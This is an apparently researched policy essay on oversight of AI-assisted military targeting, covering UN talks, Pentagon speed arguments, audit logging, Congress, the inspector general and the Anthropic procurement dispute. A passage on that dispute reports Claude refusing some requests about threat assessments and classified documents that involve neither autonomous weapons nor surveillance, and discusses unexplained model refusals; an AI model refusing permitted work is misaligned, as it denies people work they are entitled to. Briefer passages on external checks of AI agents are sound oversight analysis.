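States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, they instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*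 (2026).

Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them. Khaama Press also reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

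The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Both reactions are reasonable. Unlike earlier rounds of discussion, the mandate commits states to produce something, but a state that opposes binding rules can block them again in 2028.

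Even a strong agreement may not affect decision-support systems like Maven. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, while these systems leave the attack to a person. If states ban such weapons but don't regulate software that recommends targets, a military could comply by leaving the final decision to a person, even if that person had only a few seconds to make it.

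### The case for speed

Hegseth argued for speed in September when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). On this view, an enemy who decides faster will strike first, and a safeguard that delays a good decision also leads to deaths. The argument also holds that the military can speed up the software without giving up accountability, because commanders stay responsible. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself".

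The department has begun to build this view into its procedures. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to get anti-drone systems to troops faster. It requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and officials may grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The memo doesn't change the rules for operating the systems once troops have them.

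Counting delay as a harm is sound in principle. Chow's rule already includes a penalty for abstaining, and an official who ignores it will abstain too often. If a wrong approval does 20 units of harm and a further check does 1, the official should approve without the check only if the system is at least 95% likely to be safe. If delay leaves troops exposed and raises the harm of checking to 2, the threshold falls to 90%. But officials may give delay too much weight, because they know its length exactly and have to guess the chance of an accident. Requiring a signed explanation for each rejection makes this problem worse unless approvals need one too.

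The best evidence for speed comes from cases with a physical deadline. A committee has no time to deliberate when a missile will arrive in a minute or a small drone appears a few hundred metres away. The war in Ukraine also supports buying drones and defences quickly. The Korea Times reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties there. But that figure measures the effect of a weapon, not what Ukraine would lose if its staff spent another ten minutes checking a building.

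There is little public evidence on whether reviewing fixed targets for longer before a planned strike causes a force to lose more wars, battles or soldiers, and no published comparison measures the effect. Surprise has value in an opening strike like the one at Minab, but a force that chooses the date of its attack can finish its checks beforehand.

The argument from responsibility is also incomplete. A commander who expects punishment for a mistake has good reason to ask questions, but can't ask about a 2019 note that nobody passed on. Fear of punishment can improve a decision only if someone investigates and the commander expects the result to matter.

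### When approval stops being judgement

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, describes how a person can keep the authority to decide while losing the ability to judge independently. The software first ranks and filters the information. Fast operations then leave less time to consider alternatives, and each good result makes people less inclined to question the next one. If the same data systems also report the effects of a strike, staff may mistake the software's consistency for proof that it was right.

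This account of how an approval gate can stay in place but lose its value seems correct. It fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a reviewer who misses most errors can make decisions worse than no review would. But Annett and Giordano call the effects on people's thinking measurable without giving measurements. The evidence has to come from experiments, and their results are mixed. Cadets at West Point resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and Israeli soldiers were more reluctant to approve strikes when the information came from AI. Neither experiment had people work quickly for weeks with software that was nearly always right.

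The number of strikes in a day can't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. Critics often cite the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, when US forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets. War on the Rocks converts this into roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision, which assumes that one person or team considered every target in turn, and only during that day. Fourteen teams working in parallel could have spent 20 minutes on each target, and planners had prepared many of the targets long before. Logs could show how careful the review was if they recorded when a reviewer opened a file, what the reviewer looked at and when the approval came.

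*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues from the author's combat experience that AI should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but never make them, because such fighting requires people to infer intent from context. In August 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers.

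The story is honest, but it supports only part of that conclusion. A person made this mistake with several sources in agreement, so it isn't evidence that people judge well under pressure. Ramos accepts that software that compared the sensors and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which is an argument for giving people an additional source of evidence, much like the one for the Vincennes and Patriot crews. Ramos also suggests that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, which is less cluttered than a city street, but the Patriot's two friendly-fire losses are a reason for caution even there.

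A rule based on the critics' argument could set a minimum review time, which would be easy to log, but officers could wait it out while doing something else. Requiring new evidence, such as the recent photograph suggested for Minab, is probably better, especially if the approver must record what it shows about the building's use. None of the texts in the table requires anything of this kind, so a force can truthfully report that a person approved every strike without answering the critics' main objection.

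### Redesigning the review

The article in War on the Rocks accepts much of both arguments. It argues that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight and also work at the speed AI makes possible. It therefore recommends that allied governments agree now, before they fully integrate these systems, on which judgements must remain human. It also recommends that they use AI to challenge the case for a target as well as to find the target.

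The article's example is a possible strike on a commander who is responsible for many deaths and is in a crowded district. The strike would be lawful, but the commander is in contact with people exploring a ceasefire, and the strike would almost certainly end the talks. Then the commander prepares to leave for an unknown destination. A model can retrieve similar cases or list the allies who might object, but it can't determine how to weigh a chance of peace against a chance to stop further attacks, so a person should make that choice and answer for it.

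This is a good reason to reserve some judgements for people, but a list of reserved judgements wouldn't prevent every mistake. At Minab, people decided whether to strike, but their record was wrong about what the building was. Whether a building is a school is a factual question, and software with recent images might answer it better than a tired officer with an old file. Governments may therefore want to reserve decisions about values for people while requiring both people and software to check the facts.

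AI could help check those facts. One model might propose the warehouse as a target while a second looks for signs of civilian use, such as a new entrance, a business listing or an unexplained gap in the record. The benefit depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first model and the human reviewers. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and the reviewers miss four of them. If the second model independently catches 80% of errors, about one would remain. If it relies on the same outdated database as the reviewers, it could miss all four.

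The article also acknowledges that software can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning may take up the time it saved. Opaque reasoning also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. After a US strike in Kabul in 2021 killed the wrong people, a review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. An inquiry can't do that for a model unless the system has kept its inputs and intermediate steps.

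For now, this proposal rests mainly on reasoning and on results from other fields. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests, outside checks stopped AI agents much more reliably than the agents stopped themselves, but the agents were doing office tasks with clear requirements. Palantir's new functions for re-examining target intelligence are close to what the article proposes, but nobody has published their error rates. The idea is promising enough to test, but the evidence doesn't justify a force cutting its human reviewers.

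### Judging people and machines together

In *Fighting with Data*, published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that knowledge in a headquarters comes from the whole arrangement of people, data, software, displays and procedures. Pfaff says the military should assess how well this arrangement fits the conditions in which it operates, whereas testers usually measure the model, or sometimes the model and its user.

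Part of the argument is that past accuracy is a poor guide to some kinds of advice. If a classifier labels a vehicle as a tank, an analyst can check the image, but when a model predicts what an enemy will do or recommends a plan, there may be no right answer to compare it with. Even the best available plan can fail, and a plan based on a meaningless pattern can succeed. Judging such advice by whether it agrees with an officer's experience doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards advice that repeats the officer's biases.

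Pfaff proposes three measures. Representational fit is whether the arrangement makes the situation easier to understand. Inferential fit is whether it helps people form and test plausible explanations. Adaptive fit is whether feedback improves their decisions over time. In Pfaff's example, software detects that a group of armoured vehicles is spread out in an unusual way. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby such as air defences. They tell the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and it revises its assessment as new evidence arrives.

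The three measures also apply to the warehouse. Its record has good representational fit if an officer can see that the photograph is three years old. Inferential fit requires the staff to consider that a civilian business may have moved in, and to look for evidence that would distinguish it from a rocket store. Adaptive fit requires an analyst's correction to reach the targeting database and change the next recommendation. At Minab, that connection was broken. Testing Maven's image models alone would not have revealed this, but following a correction from the analyst's screen to the strike list could have.

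Pfaff draws on military doctrine, cognitive science and the philosophy of knowledge to show that testing only the model misses important failures, but does not establish that units with better "fit" make fewer mistakes. The measures also need a fixed scoring method, or a headquarters that likes its new software could rate its own understanding as excellent. An exercise with planted errors, like those described earlier, would provide one if it tested the whole staff together with the software. Testers could count the false targets that reach the strike list and the real ones the staff wrongly reject. Advice about an enemy's intentions is harder to score, but the officer playing the enemy can write down each intention before the software predicts it.

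## Who checks the decision-makers: legislatures, inspectors, courts and suppliers

A headquarters that scores its own exercises is marking its own work, and a commander can often override the warning or second opinion that stands in the way of a strike. People outside the chain of command are harder to overrule, but most of them learn about a mistake months later, and they depend on records that the armed forces keep. In the United States, they have these powers:

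| Who checks | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Documents and classified briefings that the Pentagon provides | Testimony and papers by subpoena, if the majority agrees; limits on spending |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Most of the department's records, unless the defence secretary blocks an inquiry on national-security grounds | Documents, but not the adoption of a recommendation |
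| Courts | Evidence that the parties file, some of it in secret | Obedience to an order, once someone entitled to sue has won |
| Suppliers | Their product's behaviour in tests, and whatever the contract lets them see of its use | Nothing, though they can refuse to sell or build limits into the product |

### What Congress has asked for

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that an approval button doesn't prove that a person is in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher, raised the question of whether anyone can audit such decisions afterwards. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that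 the ability to tell whether AI contributed to a particular harm is limited.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which can't pass legislation, held a hearing that put good questions on the record, but nobody who ran military AI systems was there to answer them. The hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. The submitted documents include +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender but nothing from the US military.

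The armed services committees have more power, because they write the annual defence bill. In June, the Senate committee voted 18–9 for a version that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office to 25% of its travel money until he handed over several overdue items. These include the investigations of the Minab school strike and of three strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that the bill requires unredacted investigations "including all relevant supporting documents". That wording could cover any records Maven may have kept of the school.

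A provision from Representative Sara Jacobs in the House committee's bill requires the Minab report within 30 days of its completion. This gives the Pentagon an easy way to delay, because the 30 days may never start if the department decides when the work is complete. The Associated Press wrote in June that the investigation was believed to have ended in May, but in October a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times carried, that it was still going on. The Senate's version avoids this problem by keeping the money frozen until the documents arrive.

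It is less clear whether a travel cap would put enough pressure on the office. The fiscal year began on 1 October, so an office that spends evenly would use 25% of its travel budget by the end of December, and a cap that became law around then would take effect almost at once. But Congress enacted a similar limit the year before, and Copp and Robertson write in *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* that it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the threshold. Senators had sought the full video of US strikes on suspected drug boats in the previous year's bill, and they were still asking for it in June.

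None of the new provisions had become law by mid-November. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Hindustan Times' *What is the new NDAA bill?*, but the Senate needs 60 votes to move forward. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with the defence budget.

The election of 3 November may matter more than the bill. Democrats won both chambers and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, with Adam Smith and Jack Reed in line to lead the two armed services committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In October, more than 70 Democrats could only write to Hegseth about civilian casualties. Their party will be able to issue subpoenas once it holds the majority, although the administration can still resist one in court for months.

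### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon's inspector general audits the department internally. In May 2026, it reviewed a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. In February 2025, seven objectives were mostly complete and four were partly complete. By July 2025, all 11 were at risk. When the plan's last year ended that September, the department had fully met none of them.

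In between, two senior officials had proposed cutting back the civilian protection center or closing it. The Army's proposal would also have scrapped the plan. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but many offices acted as if he had. The steering committee had met seven times in two years, but as of September 2025 it had not met since December 2024. Commands lost or reassigned many of the staff who did this work. The Army stopped paying for instructors who taught officers to challenge a plan from the enemy's or a civilian's point of view.

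It also stopped funding a database that would have collected reports of civilian harm in a standard form. According to the inspectors' summary, the database was on track for first use in October 2025, but an appendix notes that test users had found it unusable, so it might have been late anyway. The database could have helped the military corroborate reports of civilian harm. On the day the review became public, the top US commander for the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026).

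One finding relevant to the use of confidence scores is that the Joint Staff had not set standard levels of confidence that an officer must have before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan required only standard terminology. That may be a fair reading of the plan, but without standard levels, two commands can both report a positive identification after accepting very different chances of error.

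The review also exposed the limits of the inspectors' power. Policy officials refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the software that tracked the plan's progress. The inspectors recommended a plan for complying with the laws on civilian harm. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, answered that the department already complied, partly because the center still had full-time staff. The inspectors disagreed and marked the recommendation "unresolved". They can keep it open and ask again, but they can't order anyone to act.

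Some critics doubt the inspectors' independence. The administration dismissed the previous inspector general, and Just Security reports concerns about the successor's earlier ties to the administration. A former official at the civilian protection center told The Intercept that the review was a "whitewash". But the inspectors wrote that the department may have broken federal law, which counts against that criticism. A stronger objection is that the review came late. The inspectors finished gathering evidence in September 2025, five months before the Minab strike, and published eight months later.

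Others can use the findings even if the department ignores them. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Smith told the Army's leader the Pentagon was "in violation of the law right now on civilian harm". Starting in January, he may be able to demand an answer. The inspectors have also begun evaluating how Southern Command, which carried out the boat strikes, selects its targets.

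### Why an audit needs records of AI use

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Minab investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. To judge that, investigators need a record of what the system displayed on the day of the strike, because Palantir has since changed Maven and today's version could give a different result for the same target.

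A useful log would record the software version, the source and date of each input, the recommendation and its confidence, and the threshold in force. It would also include any warnings, the files the reviewer opened, and the reason for approval. Investigators could then rerun that version with one input changed. If the school drops off the target list when the analyst's 2019 note replaces the old database entry, bad data caused the error. If it stays on the list, the fault lies at least partly in how the software uses its data. With a language model, investigators would have to repeat each run several times because its answers vary.

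Auditors also need records of the strikes that went well. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes and 20 turn out to be mistakes, 15 of them on targets that AI proposed. That sounds bad for the AI, but it depends on how many targets the AI proposed altogether:

| Targets AI proposed, out of 1,000 | Error rate for AI's targets | Error rate for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 5.0% | 0.7% |

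In the first row, the AI's targets are mistakes about a third as often as the others, and in the second, seven times as often. An inspector who has files only on the 20 mistakes can't tell which row is true. Even with full records, the comparison could mislead if staff gave the AI the easier targets, so the log should also record each target's type.

The command under investigation shouldn't be able to edit or delete these logs. A copy held by the inspector general would be safer. The logs would contain secret sources, but inspectors already have staff cleared to read such material.

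### Anthropic's two limits

Suppliers can act before a strike by restricting how their models are used. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. It refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and Anthropic refused.

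On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. His department then ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for it. Thubron notes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that companies had until then associated this label mainly with foreign adversaries.

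The government had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law was unlawful because that law covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

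The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law, two to one. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting its contract terms, not for its public views. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't reach a contractor who is open about its restrictions.

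Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that seventeen former national-security officials supported Anthropic and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. For now both rulings stand, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contractors' military work.

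### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's best argument for limiting how its models are used is that a maker knows where its model fails. It told the Pentagon that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and the inconsistent advice and overconfident agents in the tests described earlier support that claim. An aircraft manufacturer that knows a wing will crack above a certain load similarly sets the limit itself rather than leaving it to the customer.

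This argument doesn't cover surveillance, because a more reliable model would make surveillance of Americans more effective and therefore more dangerous. Anthropic's objection to this use is based on concerns about privacy and power. An AI company has no special expertise in those subjects, but any company may decline work it thinks is wrong.

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, so a supplier shouldn't be able to forbid a use that Congress has made lawful, least of all during a war. A commander who has seen a tool refuse ordinary work also has reason to wonder what it will do in an emergency. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), on the opinion site PJ Media, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and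 intercepted messages about violence. None of those tasks involves an autonomous weapon or is obviously mass surveillance.

These are good reasons to buy a different model, but weaker reasons to stop other companies from using Claude in military work, as the designation does. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the former officials pointed out that Hegseth announced the decision four days before he issued the formal finding, and that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity capabilities. Both facts make the claim of an urgent risk harder to believe, though the appeals court found that the department had ample support for it.

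The ruling could also affect abstention. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, a supplier might hesitate to build in any refusal the Pentagon hasn't asked for, including one that protects against errors. A model may decline because its answer would probably be wrong or because its maker forbids the task, and an officer waiting for an answer may not know which. Contracts could reduce this problem by listing every kind of refusal in advance and requiring the model to give its reason. The department could then test for unlisted refusals before a war.

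### What other laboratories accepted

Within a day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to provide its models on classified networks. It accepted their use for "all lawful purposes", but its contract bars using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. A few days later it added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept control of its safety software and runs the models only in the cloud, which makes it hard to build them into a drone.

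Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on weapons sound alike, but Anthropic's would apply whatever the Pentagon's policy was, while OpenAI's depends on that policy. The current policy, Directive 3000.09, lets senior officials approve weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each one. OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed. If so, a looser directive later would not weaken OpenAI's limit, but the contract would not prevent anything the present directive allows.

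Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to all lawful uses. Google reportedly did the same in April, with a statement that its AI isn't intended for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

Suppliers will find any of these limits hard to enforce on a network they can't inspect. OpenAI has its own cleared engineers involved, so it is more likely to notice a breach than if it had only a written promise. But those engineers couldn't tell the public what they had seen, and OpenAI would risk a valuable contract by complaining. Competition further weakens suppliers' bargaining position, as the Pentagon showed when it replaced one company's terms with another's in about a day.

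### Why few cases reach a judgment

Anthropic got two rulings within seven months because it had a contract, money for lawyers and a law that let it sue. The families in Minab have much less chance of being heard in court. American law generally bars compensation claims against the government for harm suffered abroad or caused by combat. Judges also tend to treat the choice of a target as a political question for the president and Congress.

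In 2010, the same appeals court in Washington refused to hear a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners said the government had wrongly linked the factory to terrorism, but the court did not decide whether they were right. In 2017 it dismissed, for the same reason, a case about a drone strike in Yemen, and one judge wrote separately that congressional oversight of such strikes was failing too.

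Even when a case can proceed, the government may withhold evidence by claiming that its release would endanger national security, which sometimes ends the case. In the Anthropic dispute, the appeals court refused in the spring to pause the designation, partly because it saw the company's losses as mainly financial, while the Pentagon's interest was in managing wartime procurement. Judges who defer this much to the Pentagon over a software contract are unlikely to question its choice of military targets.

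Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knew that Maven misses trucks under a certain kind of netting would use that netting. But the public also can't see how often Maven is wrong, how many warnings commanders override, or the classified annex to the president's June memorandum on AI. The government also withholds unclassified material, including the targeting doctrine revised in April and passages of the inspector general's review blacked out as "controlled unclassified information". An enemy would learn much less from total error rates for a whole campaign than from the weaknesses of a particular sensor, so the case for hiding those error rates is weaker.

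### Germany after Kunduz

Germany's constitution requires the parliament's defence committee to open an investigation if a quarter of its members ask for one. The committee then has the powers of a committee of inquiry, including the power to summon witnesses. The opposition can therefore start an inquiry that the government would rather avoid, an option that the minority in Congress lacks.

The committee used these powers after a strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. A German colonel, Georg Klein, called in American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The bombs killed around 100 people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. Klein had relied on an informant who reported that only insurgents were there, and on infrared video in which people appeared as dots. No AI was involved, but the error resembles those a decision-support system can produce,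 because the video showed that people were present but not who they were.

Before the inquiry began, a minister and the country's top general lost their jobs because of press reports that the defence ministry had held back early evidence of civilian deaths. The committee spent nearly two years on the inquiry and questioned Klein, ministers and Chancellor Angela Merkel. Its members split along party lines, with the governing parties finding the order mistaken in hindsight but understandable, and the opposition disagreeing.

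Victims' relatives could also sue, and German judges examined the strike instead of refusing the case. The relatives lost in 2016, when the Federal Court of Justice held that the state's ordinary liability for its officials doesn't extend to combat abroad, and that Klein had in any case not breached his duties. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately.

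Germany's stronger oversight didn't bring the families a court victory, and it dealt with one strike, not thousands. But parliament and the courts could work out what Klein had known, partly because the jets' video and radio traffic survived. If software had proposed the target, they would also have needed a record of what was on his screen.
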